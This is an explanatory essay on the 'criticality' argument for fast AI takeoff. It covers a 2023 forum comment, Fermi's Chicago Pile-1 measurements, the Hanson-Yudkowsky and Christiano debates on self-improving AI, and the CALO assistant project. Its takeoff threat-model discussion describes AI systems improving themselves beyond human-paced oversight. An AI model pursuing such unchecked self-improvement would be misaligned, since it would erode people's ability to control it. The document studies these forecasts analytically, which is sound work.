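# Whether existing AI components could quickly be combined into a general system, and how the criticality argument has been assessed

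## The claim that existing parts could quickly become a general system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that could do most of the tasks people can do, including tasks it had not seen before. Researchers disagree about how far off it is, and much of the disagreement is about what is still missing. Some think the field lacks basic ideas, while others think the ideas already exist in many separate projects and only need to be combined. The criticality argument starts from the second view and adds that existing AI systems could do much of the combining themselves, so the work could be finished quickly.

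A commenter briefly made this argument beneath *AGI in sight*, a post published on 18 February 2023 by Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety. The commenter pointed to robotics transformers (neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements) and to Gato, a single network from the laboratory DeepMind that could play video games, caption pictures and steer a robot arm. If AGI was extremely close, the commenter argued, the reason was "criticality". Working memory, robot control, perception and "scratch" spaces in which a system can model three-dimensional relationships all existed, but in separate papers. People would normally need years, likely a decade, to build them into increasingly complex systems, but the commenter thought current AI "may be good enough to bootstrap there in a short time", given a very large budget for robots and computing.

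The word "criticality" comes from nuclear physics, where it marks the point at which a chain reaction keeps itself going. The commenter hedged the claim by opening with "if" and using "may" as the main verb, so it describes how AGI could be close without predicting that it is.

### Terms

A component, or module, is a part of an AI system that does one job and that engineers can build and test separately. For example, a phone's speech recogniser turns sound into text, and engineers can measure its mistakes without the rest of the phone.

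Integration is the work of making components function together as one system. Setting a kitchen timer by voice, for example, requires a speech recogniser, a program to interpret the request, and a clock. If the recogniser mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty", the clock will count down fifty minutes even though it is working correctly. Integration includes handling interfaces, timing and errors that pass from one part to the next, and testing one part alone will not reveal problems of this kind.

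General capability means competence across most tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones. An office temp who in one week drafts letters, learns a strange booking program and calms an angry customer has it to an ordinary human degree, while a chess program has none. Writers disagree widely about how much capability counts as AGI. Conjecture held that general AIs already existed but were too weak to count as "True AGIs", and a reader of *AGI in sight* complained that language models already qualify under the broadest definition. In a separate forum discussion, a commenter who also appealed to criticality listed eight senses of "AGI", ranging from conversation as fluent as the median person's, which the commenter thought months away at most, to beating people at every task. How easy it is to defend the claim that existing parts suffice for AGI depends on which sense its author means.

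Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, unless a writer sets another limit.

A harness, or scaffold, is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it make repeated attempts. With a harness, a chatbot that could otherwise only describe a train journey can look up the timetable, recall that the traveller hates early starts, and try again if a booking fails.

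### Conjecture's post and its readers

Conjecture's post *AGI in sight* supported the claim with a list of recent systems. For agents, it named Agent57 and DreamerV3, which learn to play video games, and Gato. For images and sound, it named Stable Diffusion (which makes pictures from text), Whisper (which transcribes speech) and CLIP (which matches pictures with captions). It also listed ChatGPT and similar models as able to do nearly every language task, and included an entry for manipulating people that named no system. The robot entry at first listed only Boston Dynamics. After a reader replied that robotics was moving more slowly than the other areas, the authors added DayDreamer, VideoDex and RT-1, research projects in which robots learn from trial, video or demonstration.

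From this list, Conjecture concluded that there was a significant probability of AGI in less than five years, i.e. before February 2028. It also said it could think of no obstacle that would take more than six months of serious effort to overcome. The six-month figure alone doesn't determine how long AGI would take, because that also depends on whether the obstacles can be worked on in parallel. If there were ten obstacles and each took six months, separate teams working at the same time could overcome them all in six months, but the work would take five years if each obstacle became visible only after the previous one was solved.

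*AGI in sight* also asked readers who saw major obstacles to say so without describing them, presumably to avoid helping anyone build AGI, and as a result the debate had few specifics. Readers objected that the six-month claim was not a common view in machine learning. One bet that ten authors sampled from the field's main conferences would name more than ten well-defined obstacles. Another answered that specialists rarely see the whole field, and that they would correctly identify the bottlenecks but misjudge how soon someone would overcome them.

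A reader of *AGI in sight*, whose own median estimate for AGI was eight or nine years, raised a more concrete objection. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo took at least a year and a half to reach professional standard, its protein-structure program AlphaFold took at least three years, and OpenAI's system for the video game Dota took at least two and a half. All three projects had large, well-funded teams and worked on problems that suited the methods of the time. The reader granted that resources had grown since, but asked what model of research could make six months plausible for every remaining problem. Other readers' estimates ranged from about three years' worth of research hurdles to twenty years. These are forum opinions, and only the three project lengths can be checked.

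Conjecture expected companies to use their resources to remove the remaining obstacles. The commenter added the idea that AI itself might do this work, which turns a claim about short timelines into one about criticality.

### Five premises

Taken apart, the comment rests on five premises:

1. The parts exist.
2. Joined together, they give general capability.
3. People would need about a decade to join them.
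4. Current AI can do most of the joining.
5. The budget for robots and computing is available.

The argument needs parts that work as well inside a larger system as they did in their papers, and at the level the whole system requires, so finding papers that describe the parts is not enough to support it. A reader of *AGI in sight* noted that researchers choose problems on which they think AI has a chance of beating people. Record scores therefore leave out the problems nobody expected AI to solve. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* discusses a related point from the economist Joshua Gans, that users care whether a system will manage their particular task but mostly see a benchmark average, and that greater scale raises the average without removing rare failures.

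Failures that are rare in each component become common when many components are combined. If a task needs ten components in a row, each works 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole system works about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Another reader pointed out that robots' mistakes are more serious because they break things.

Some abilities may not exist as parts. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* discusses sample efficiency, the ability to learn a new idea or skill from a few examples or practice sessions. A teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions of hours. The essay suggests that the term may be a crude label for many entangled capabilities. If so, developers can't take sample efficiency from one paper and add it to another system, and the commenter's inventory is incomplete. A system that learned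 unfamiliar jobs about as quickly as a person does would supply the missing ability.

Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* raises an objection that is less of a problem for the premise. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher calls large language models "language processors", and the article adds that they reproduce only the brain's language abilities, not perception, memory or navigation. This counts against the view that a text model is enough by itself, but the commenter was looking for perception and memory in other papers.

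An old dispute bears on whether the parts, once joined, would amount to general capability. In online debates about takeoff, people contrast the economist Robin Hanson, who pictures advanced AI as many separate modules in one intricate system, with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pictures something nearer to a simple, general method of optimisation. Hanson's picture is usually associated with slow progress, since every module needs its own work, and Yudkowsky's with fast progress. The 2023 comment combines a modular system like Hanson's with the fast progress Yudkowsky expects, and relies on AI labour to develop the modules quickly enough.

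This premise would gain support if a combined system handled tasks that neither its parts nor its builders had prepared for, and lose support if adding parts left the system no better or made it worse. *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (2024) models how the second outcome could happen. It simulates AI systems of growing complexity, using benchmark performance as a proxy for both capability and complexity, and finds that performance can become unstable once a system crosses an upper "criticality threshold". This is almost the opposite of the commenter's sense of the term, because the critical point here is where progress stalls. The paper simulates hypothetical scenarios under the researchers' own assumptions and tests no real system. Its result is a reason to watch for such a threshold, but does not show where a real one might lie.

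The commenter's figure of a decade is a guess with no calculation behind it, but it is the baseline for judging how much time AI could save. The best evidence for checking it would be the record of projects in which teams combined many separately built components. If such teams regularly succeeded in a year or two, the estimate would be too long and AI's help would matter less. If they still had only a narrow system after a decade, the estimate would be too short and there would be more time for AI to save than the commenter supposed.

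The speed in the argument comes from the premise that current AI can do most of the joining, which one may call the bootstrapping claim. But "most" is not enough to reach months. Treat the decade as 120 months of work, let AI do its share instantly, and let people do the rest at their usual pace:

| Share of the work AI takes over | Time that remains |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 months |
| 80% | 24 months |
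| 95% | 6 months |
| 99% | about 5 weeks |

The table does not count the time AI would need for its own share of the work, so integration would take somewhat longer than it shows. It also leaves out the possibility that AI might speed up the work left to people, which would shorten the total. Even so, if AI did four-fifths of the integration, two years of work would remain, which is too slow for a fast takeoff.

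The bootstrapping claim would gain support from two comparable projects in which the team with AI help delivered a working system many times sooner than the team without it. Faster programming would not be enough evidence, because a team can write its code in half the time and still wait for tests, robots, or agreement about an interface. The help could also come from something other than an AI engineer, such as the automatic search through combinations of modules sketched in another comment under the post. The claim would be doubtful if people kept having to step in where parts meet, however much code the AI had written.

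The commenter assumed the budget without arguing for it. In the same exchange, a participant blamed the slow progress of robotics on scale, saying that only hundreds of suitable machines existed and that each cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A programme with thousands of robots and enough computing power for them would support that assumption, while a price higher than any company or government would pay would undermine it.

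Delays that money cannot shorten would also weaken the claim. A laboratory can run a thousand robots side by side, but each trial still takes as long as the physical movement, and the next round may have to wait for results from the last. One reader of *AGI in sight* wrote that many obstacles cannot be solved with money. Another pointed to self-driving cars, where companies had spent billions over a decade on a clear goal and made less progress than people had expected. The reader who thought robotics was lagging also considered it mostly irrelevant to the risk from AGI. If reasoning and planning are what matter, robots could be left out, which would remove much of the hardware budget and one of the parts that is hardest to integrate.

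### Joining the parts, and joining them fast

The comment combines two claims. The first is that engineers can join existing parts into a general system, which requires that the parts exist, that together they provide general capability, and that someone funds the work. The second is that this can happen within months, which also requires the bootstrapping claim to be true. If a general system appeared after twelve years of integration, the commenter would be right about the parts but wrong about the speed. A demonstration that parts work together is evidence about speed only if we know how long the integration took and who did it.

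Many people accept that the parts exist but doubt that they could quickly be combined. In a forum discussion about why impressive language models had led to so few products, one commenter thought that most of the pieces of AGI already existed, but that two or three steps remained and each would probably need some annoying engineering. Some of the commenter's acquaintances gave seven years as their median estimate, but the commenter thought it was closer to a minimum. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a similar point in an interview that *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes. He said that the models can look as if they do everything, but that more work is needed to fix the issues and make them reliable. He thought language models were unlikely to have disappointing economic value, but said that if they did, the reason would be a lack of reliability.

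The discussion about products also includes an example of a software change for which coding was only a small part of the delay. The team behind the forum LessWrong had added a feature for short posts, but had not made those posts appear on users' profile pages. A participant who knew the work estimated that this would take about a day to build and a week to review and merge. A couple of years later it still hadn't been done, because the small team had a long queue of other jobs and deciding between them also took effort. The same participant thought that turning a language model into a dependable tool for summarising research was a much harder problem. An AI that writes code would shorten the day of building, but for the bootstrapping claim to hold, it would also have to shorten the week of review and the two years in the queue.

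## The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits can cause others to split. According to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a history of the first reactors, a uranium atom releases two or three neutrons when it splits. Some of these neutrons escape, some are absorbed by atoms that don't split, and some split other atoms. One number determines whether the process dies out or grows. Writers who apply the word "criticality" to AI, as the 2023 commenter did, suggest that AI progress may depend on a similar number.

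### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new events each event causes. For a reactor, *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) defines it as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation.

Suppose k is 0.5 and 100 atoms split. They cause 50 more splits, those cause 25, and the chain dies out after about 200 splits, counting the original 100. The total for each starting event is 1 + k + k² + k³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. This gives 2 events at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99, so most of the increase comes between 0.9 and 0.99.

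At k = 1, each generation is as large as the last. When k is above 1, the generations grow, and after n generations the size is kⁿ times the original. With k = 1.1, 100 events become about 260 after ten generations and about 1.4 million after a hundred.

The multiplication factor, k, gives the growth per generation, so the speed of the process also depends on how long a generation lasts. Suppose AI research reached k = 1.1, so that each round of improvements caused another round 10% larger. The size of the rounds would double in a little over seven generations. That would take about 22 months if a generation lasted three months, and about a week if it lasted a day. AI research would be critical in both cases, but only the second looks like a fast takeoff.

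### Chicago Pile-1

Physicists led by Enrico Fermi first achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a heap of graphite blocks and lumps of uranium. The graphite slowed the neutrons, making them much more likely to split the rare type of uranium atom (0.7% of natural uranium) that the reaction depends on. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the 2025 online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists 330 tonnes of graphite and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide.

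According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*, the pile was the 31st experimental pile, and the team began work on it on 16 November 1942, working around the clock to stack 57 layers. Reed counts about 90 piles in six countries between 1939 and the end of 1946, some of which contained no uranium and served only to test materials.

Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) describes how the team tracked the approach to k = 1. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and the next morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They needed no outside source of neutrons, because uranium gives off a few on its own. As k rose, each of these neutrons started a longer chain, and the foil's measured radioactivity increased.

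The formula for the total turns such readings into a forecast. If each starting neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons, the inverse is 1 − k, which falls to zero when the pile becomes critical. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), a history of wartime measurements, credits Fermi with establishing the method of plotting this inverse as the assembly grows to predict where the curve will reach zero. Fermi also corrected for the growing size of the pile by dividing the square of its effective radius by the foil count.

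| Layers in place | Foil count per minute | Size-corrected inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 41 | 850 | 98 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The curve reached zero at about layer 56. Well before that, the team had put strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile. Once a day, they took the strips out, with precautions, to check how close the pile was to critical. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes the same routine and adds that any one of the strips was enough to keep the pile below critical. The team stopped building at layer 57.

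Early readings would have given a poorer forecast. A straight line through the values for layers 15 and 29 reaches zero at about layer 49, one through layers 41 and 47 at about layer 54, and one through layers 51 and 54 at about layer 56. The estimate improved as the pile approached the threshold, and it erred on the safe side by predicting the threshold too early.

Tests of the separate materials were less precise. The team had used smaller experiments to estimate what k would be for each arrangement of uranium and graphite if it extended forever and lost no neutrons at its edges. Fermi later found that these estimates were too low by about 0.003 or 0.004, and the pile became critical before the planned sphere was complete. With all the cadmium out, the finished pile had a k of about 1.0006, so the error in the estimates was at least five times as large as the amount by which k exceeded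 1. The tests gave the team good reason to expect the pile to work, but they had to take measurements on the whole assembly to find the layer at which it would become critical.

At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. Fermi reported that the intensity doubled roughly every minute with the cadmium fully removed, while later accounts, including *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, say every two minutes. Later writers may have confused the doubling time with the "relaxation time", which Fermi gave as two minutes and which normally means the time in which intensity grows by a factor of about 2.7. The average generation would last about a twentieth of a second if the doubling time was one minute, or a tenth if it was two.

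This is very slow by nuclear standards. *Critical Assemblies* (2021), another history of the wartime work, notes that prompt neutrons appear within a trillionth of a second, while others, the delayed neutrons, appear later. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* puts the margin these delayed neutrons provide at about 0.65%. Since k was only 0.06% above 1, the chain reaction couldn't grow without them, so their delay slowed its growth. If prompt neutrons alone could have sustained the reaction, the number of neutrons would have doubled in a small fraction of a second. Instead, Fermi found it "rather easy" to hold the pile steady by hand, occasionally moving a rod a centimetre or two.

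According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, the reaction ran for 28 minutes and increased about 16,000-fold, or about fourteen doublings. The Nuclear Museum puts the output at half a watt, and ten days later the team ran the pile at about 200 watts.

Accounts differ on how close this was to disaster. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* states that a reactor explodes if k goes 0.65% beyond critical. Reed writes that a reactor cannot become a bomb, because its reaction is far too slow and it would melt long before it blew up. Reed's point rules out an explosion like a weapon's, but a pile melting or burning in the middle of Chicago would still have been a disaster.

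### The analogy from 1950 to 2026

Alan Turing applied criticality to minds in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. He suggested that most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea produces on average less than one idea in reply, and that a smallish proportion are super-critical, so one idea may grow into a whole theory. He thought animals' minds were definitely sub-critical and asked whether anyone could make a super-critical machine. He did not claim that the argument was convincing. His chain reaction consists of ideas within one mind and does not require the mind to become more capable.

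Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, moved the comparison to self-improving machines. The post retells the Chicago experiment to show that repeating a regular process can cause an abrupt change. Layer 57 of the pile was much like layer 56, and the difference between a multiplication factor (k) of 0.9994 and one of 1.0006 looks tiny, but the reaction levels off when k is below 1 and keeps growing when it is above 1. Yudkowsky proposed looking at a self-improving AI from a distance and asking what its "average neutron multiplication factor" was.

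Yudkowsky also described the analogy as inexact. Physicists can count fissions because they are all alike, but discoveries differ and have no obvious common unit. A programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so each round needs a new idea. If the easy ideas come first, k will fall as the work goes on. Chicago Pile-1 used up almost none of its uranium in 28 minutes, so its k did not fall for this reason.

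One reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* pointed out that Fermi had a powerful model and used it to predict that something large would happen between two particular layers. Another, more sympathetic to Yudkowsky's position, agreed that it still lacked a mathematical or physical model to quantify its predictions. On this reading, the Fermi story makes a threshold plausible but doesn't estimate where it is.

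The post was part of a debate with Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team introduced the mouse and pioneered networked computers, but it did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In the chain-reaction analogy, Engelbart had a real feedback loop, but its k was below 1. Yudkowsky thought that human brains had succeeded where Engelbart failed because more of their output went back into improving the process itself.

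The same book contains a 2013 technical report in which Yudkowsky tried to analyse takeoff more directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes an example from it. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky asked whether such minds would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer hardware. The example concerns the length of a generation, which is separate from k. Astral Codex Ten adds that at such speeds other inputs would limit progress, so the hardware would not arrive a million times sooner.

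The 2025 supplement again compares AI to the pile. Its page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "Probably" and stresses that k rises smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, with no change in the underlying physics. It also concedes that nobody knows how far current AI is from any such threshold. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* says that the experiment had few visible safety precautions and went well because Fermi could predict it, while no one can model AI nearly as well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their main argument, that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone, does not depend on a fast takeoff.

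### Three uses of "criticality"

Turing and Yudkowsky both applied the comparison to a single mind or machine. Other writers use "criticality" for different kinds of chain reaction, and evidence that one chain reaction sustains itself may be of little use in judging another.

As Yudkowsky uses the comparison, the chain reaction happens inside one AI system or project. An AI improves its own ability to design AI, and the improved version finds further improvements. For k to exceed 1, each improvement must lead on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, without new ideas from people.

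In a broader sense, "criticality" can describe the whole field of AI research. In a 2023 comment under *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a commenter proposed the term "Singularity Criticality" for a process that begins before any general system exists. The commenter expected AGI to consist of many components, some of which already performed well enough. Researchers could use those components to automate parts of their work, and early successes would attract more money, people and hardware. *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly says that the field has passed "some kind of criticality threshold" because new ideas now have a fair chance of working and will compound with other advances, though it adds that this is not quite self-improvement yet. The 2023 comment is more relevant here because it describes existing AI helping to assemble the general system.

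AI observably speeds up some research, but it would do so even if k were well below 1. If k is 0.5, each improvement people make leads to one more in total through AI's help. This doubles progress, but the process would still stop if people stopped contributing. A speed-up is therefore evidence that k is above zero, but it doesn't establish "Singularity Criticality", which the commenter who coined the term called an observable fact. The commenter also counted the money and staff that early successes attract as part of the chain. Including them makes the chain longer, but people remain an essential part of it.

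The third use is about physical production. In another forum discussion, a commenter defined AGI criticality as self-amplifying, exponential growth in material and equipment, as AI-controlled robots mine, manufacture and build more robots. People could supply whatever the machines could not make, until a shortage of human labour limited growth. The commenter thought this required only machines that could carry out variations on existing manufacturing tasks, not brilliant inventions. The mathematician John von Neumann had a related idea that machines above a critical size could build others more complex than themselves.

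Each sense has its own typical delay. A software change can take effect as soon as someone has tested it, but a robot factory can't begin its next generation until it has built the robots. A laboratory could have highly capable AI researchers and no robots that reproduce, or the reverse. The very large robot budget requested in the 2023 comment was for parts of the final system, and the comment included no claim that the robots would build one another.

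### What the history of explosives leaves unexplained

People sometimes cite the atomic bomb, which was far more powerful than any earlier explosive, to support the idea of a sudden takeoff. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that this confuses two kinds of suddenness. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as effective. Grace attributes the jump to the move from chemical to nuclear energy, which differ vastly in scale and have nothing in between. Older explosives also used chain reactions, so the use of a chain reaction can't explain the jump.

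The threshold in a nuclear pile can explain only a tiny part of the jump in explosive strength that came with nuclear weapons. Grace considers the possibility that the need for a critical mass prevented anyone from making feeble nuclear weapons, and so hid a gradual improvement. But scientists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually over those years, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

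The objection does not affect the comparison with a nuclear pile. Yudkowsky's 2008 story was about one assembly becoming self-sustaining, and Grace accepts that this may be an important parallel. But the argument can no longer use the bomb's huge increase in power as extra support. Expecting a similar increase from AI would require a separate reason to think that intelligence has an untapped source of gains comparable to nuclear energy.

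### Whether weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the analogy more directly. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already speed up research and change the economy. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be very fast, since Astral Codex Ten puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. It also reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

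In a 2021 forum exchange, Christiano argued that many people will work on something if it is obviously valuable, and that where there is a lot of spending, most technologies improve gradually by most measures. He thought AI should follow the same pattern unless someone gave a reason for an exception. He accepted that there were excellent arguments for making an exception for nuclear weapons, but thought Yudkowsky had not given such arguments for AI. He also thought the criticality argument would work only if one rejected the general pattern altogether.

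When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed *Takeoff Speeds* in September 2021, Yudkowsky answered that weaker versions of a technology often exist without mattering, because a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have much less than 10% of the effect. He said that there was an almost-critical pile in Chicago one hour before the critical one, and that people had experimented with nuclear systems before but got little power from them. Similarly, the Wright brothers' prototypes were not just 80% slower versions of the Flyer.

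Fermi's figures support part of what each of them said. His formula for converting foil counts into power gives about three thousandths of a watt at layer 54, so someone looking for useful energy would have found none. But the foil count had by then risen almost 300-fold since layer 15, and the team was using it to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical.

The critical pile also produced little power. Fermi stopped at 200 watts because a higher output would have exposed people outside the building to too much radiation. Large-scale production needed different machines, such as the water-cooled 250-megawatt reactors at Hanford in Washington State, which Reed says followed within two years. Similarly, if AI research became critical in some narrow sense, it might still need a good deal of ordinary construction before it had large effects.

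Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. In a pile, each generation of neutrons takes a fraction of a second whether k is 0.5 or 1.0006, while people need hours to add a layer. Once k passes 1, the reaction therefore immediately grows faster than the builders could increase it by adding layers. Christiano expected no such jump in pace with AI. In the 2021 exchange, he argued that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, it must work at about the human pace, because a much faster AI would have taken over earlier. This holds if AI's contribution increases smoothly. It could fail if AI is very fast at most of the work but still needs people for the rest, because gaining the last missing ability would then suddenly speed up the whole process.

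Yudkowsky sees the difference between humans and chimpanzees as some reason to expect such a jump. The 2025 supplement notes that human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzees' but otherwise very similar, and that only humans have been to the moon. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for a long time. He argued that AI companies do look for useful abilities, so they should find such improvements as they become available. Yudkowsky answered that humans had not evolved for nuclear engineering either, but their abilities were general enough for it. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the comparison should not count for much, and that people can pick analogies to get whichever answer they want.

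A reader of the exchange compared Yudkowsky's view to a locomotive with one important part missing, an image closer to the problem of integration than a chain reaction is. The locomotive moves only as fast as people can push it until someone fits the part, and then it accelerates to full speed. Another reader replied that real steam engines developed gradually. The first were inefficient pumps, and it took a series of improvements before an engine could move its own weight. If AI components are like the parts of the locomotive, developers will learn little about the finished system by testing an incomplete one. The steam engine history suggests instead that each partial combination should be useful for something, and should become more useful as developers add parts.

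### Measuring k for AI

The Chicago experiment shows that a process can have a sharp threshold and still give warning of it. In AI research, the warning would be a rise in how much further progress each human contribution sets off. If k increased by 0.01 a month, it would take nine months to go from 0.90 to 0.99. The total effect of each human contribution would grow from 10 to 100 in that time, so people would have nine months to notice the change, and one more month before the process sustained itself at k = 1.

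Large steps would remove most of that warning. Fermi's team added thin layers and measured as they went, so the pile could not jump from far below critical to far above it. If one new component raised k for AI research from 0.5 to 1.2, the earlier measurements would have shown only a doubling of human progress. The 2025 supplement considers a case like this, in which a system works only once the last of several necessary abilities is good enough. Component tests, which were slightly wrong even for uranium and graphite, would poorly predict when that happens.

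It is also unclear what to count in AI. Christiano suggested measuring how well AI systems make further progress in AI without human input, which is close to k in Yudkowsky's sense. But a forecast like Fermi's requires improvements of comparable size and a way to trace which ones caused which. Economists and AI laboratories have tried to estimate parts of this feedback, though no one has a measurement for AI as direct as the foil count.

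Measurements can also be wrong. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe mistakenly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be usable. According to Reed, the error pushed the German programme towards heavy water, which was hard to obtain, and none of its roughly 20 piles became critical. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made an error in the other direction. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* recounts that they had treated one form of lithium as inert, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they expected. Someone calculating k for AI could miss an important reaction in the same way.

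Pesce (2026), in *Delayed Neutrons*, argues that certain delays keep AI self-improvement slow enough for institutions to govern, much as delayed neutrons keep a reactor slow enough to control, and that these delays are eroding. Delayed neutrons controlled the speed of the Chicago reaction only because the prompt neutrons could not sustain it by themselves. By the same reasoning, slow steps such as code review, robot trials and building new hardware would hold back AI self-improvement as a whole only if the improvements that skip those steps had a k below 1.

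## CALO and Watson, two large integration projects before deep learning

Two well-documented projects provide a check on the 2023 commenter's guess that people would need about a decade to join the existing parts. CALO, which ran from 2003 to 2008, was an attempt to build one office assistant from many kinds of AI. IBM's Watson, built between about 2007 and 2011, combined more than a hundred techniques to play a television quiz. Both projects came before most of the field adopted deep learning, the training of large neural networks, so their engineers had to join parts that worked in very different ways.

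### CALO

CALO stands for "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes". DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it, and SRI International, a research institute in California, led it. According to *IRIS* (Cheyer, Park and Giuli, 2005), DARPA wanted an assistant that would gain new abilities mainly through machine learning "in the wild", without programmers changing its code. It was meant to reason, take instructions, explain what it was doing and cope with surprises. It was also meant to support all of a person's office work by organising information, preparing documents, helping people deal with one another, scheduling, tracking tasks and obtaining resources.

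SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the institute's history, describes CALO as a five-year, $150 million project with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. In 2005, Cheyer and his co-authors reported 250 people from 25 universities and companies. It is unclear from SRI's page whether the $150 million was for CALO alone or for the whole DARPA programme, Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), which also funded a second project. Many of the researchers presumably had other work, but even if 300 people each gave CALO only a fifth of their time, the total over five years would be 300 person-years.

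Each group worked on its own pieces, as MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) reported, so the pieces needed a way to exchange work and information. CALO built on an earlier SRI design in which a central program keeps a list of tasks and separate programs take on the ones they can do. For office data, the team wrote a desktop program called IRIS, which joined things at three levels:

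1. Plug-ins connected programs such as email and the calendar, so that IRIS could register which message or web page the user had open.
2. A knowledge base stored each person, file and meeting in a shared vocabulary, or ontology, of types and relations.
3. A common screen gave every part a place to display its results and suggestions.

With this arrangement, CALO should have been able to record that a project's manager had presented a particular file at a particular meeting, even if four unrelated programs held those facts. According to a talk notice from Ontolog Forum, a community of ontology specialists, the learning components could also extend and change the ontology while the system was running. This served DARPA's aim but meant the vocabulary connecting the parts could change while they were using it.

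Even the ordinary office programs, which people already used daily and which should have been the easiest parts to add, took several attempts. Cheyer and colleagues rejected one existing desktop system because it was at too early a stage. They began adapting a second, from MIT, but changed direction and finally used parts of a third, whose chief executive joined the project. They replaced their first email program with Mozilla's, which meant extending the software that linked it to the rest of the system, and they also replaced the web browser. The calendar had bugs and messy code, and two years into CALO they were looking for another.

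The team wanted to do its own daily work in IRIS, an idea it took from Douglas Engelbart, whose tool-building group was Hanson's example of a feedback loop that failed to take off. Daily use set a high standard, because people would not give up their usual email program for one that lacked spam filters or encryption. IRIS therefore needed many features that had nothing to do with learning.

### Testing an assistant that learns

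CALO's calendar assistant, PTIME, had four main components: a user interface, a link to the calendar, a constraint reasoner and a preference learner. If a user asked for a meeting with two colleagues next Tuesday afternoon, the reasoner turned the request into soft constraints, which it could relax if no time suited everyone. PTIME typically offered ten possible schedules. The preference learner then compared the schedule the user chose with the others and adjusted later suggestions.

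The project judged PTIME mainly by how much it learned, measured as improvement in a controlled setting meant to simulate a period of real use. *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) reports that, in retrospect, he and his co-authors thought CALO's evaluation had paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and usable. They would have preferred more tests with real users, but those require a system good enough for real users to adopt, which adds a lot of development work. The abstract of Yorke-Smith's 2012 talk, *Evaluating User-Adaptive Systems*, describes the same tension between needing data and having no fully functional system to collect it with.

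Yorke-Smith also warned that a score for a whole system can mislead people about one component, and vice versa. If someone rejects all ten of PTIME's schedules, for example, the cause might be a misread request, an out-of-date calendar, a fault in the reasoner or a wrong guess about the person's preferences. *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (Berry, Conley and colleagues, 2006) lists usability, coordination between agents and robust execution among the challenges of building PTIME as part of CALO.

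### What became of CALO

CALO's results went into several separate products. DARPA reports that the US Army built elements of PAL into its Command Post of the Future, which shows different streams of data on one display. The Kurzweil Library's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) noted that SRI made a version of the assistant, CALO Express, that worked with Microsoft Outlook and PowerPoint. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* also lists a news service, a calendar app and a travel guide among the products that drew on the research.

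CALO's best-known descendant is Siri, which SRI created from its work on personal assistants and made a separate company in 2007. Apple bought the company in 2010 and later built the assistant into the iPhone.

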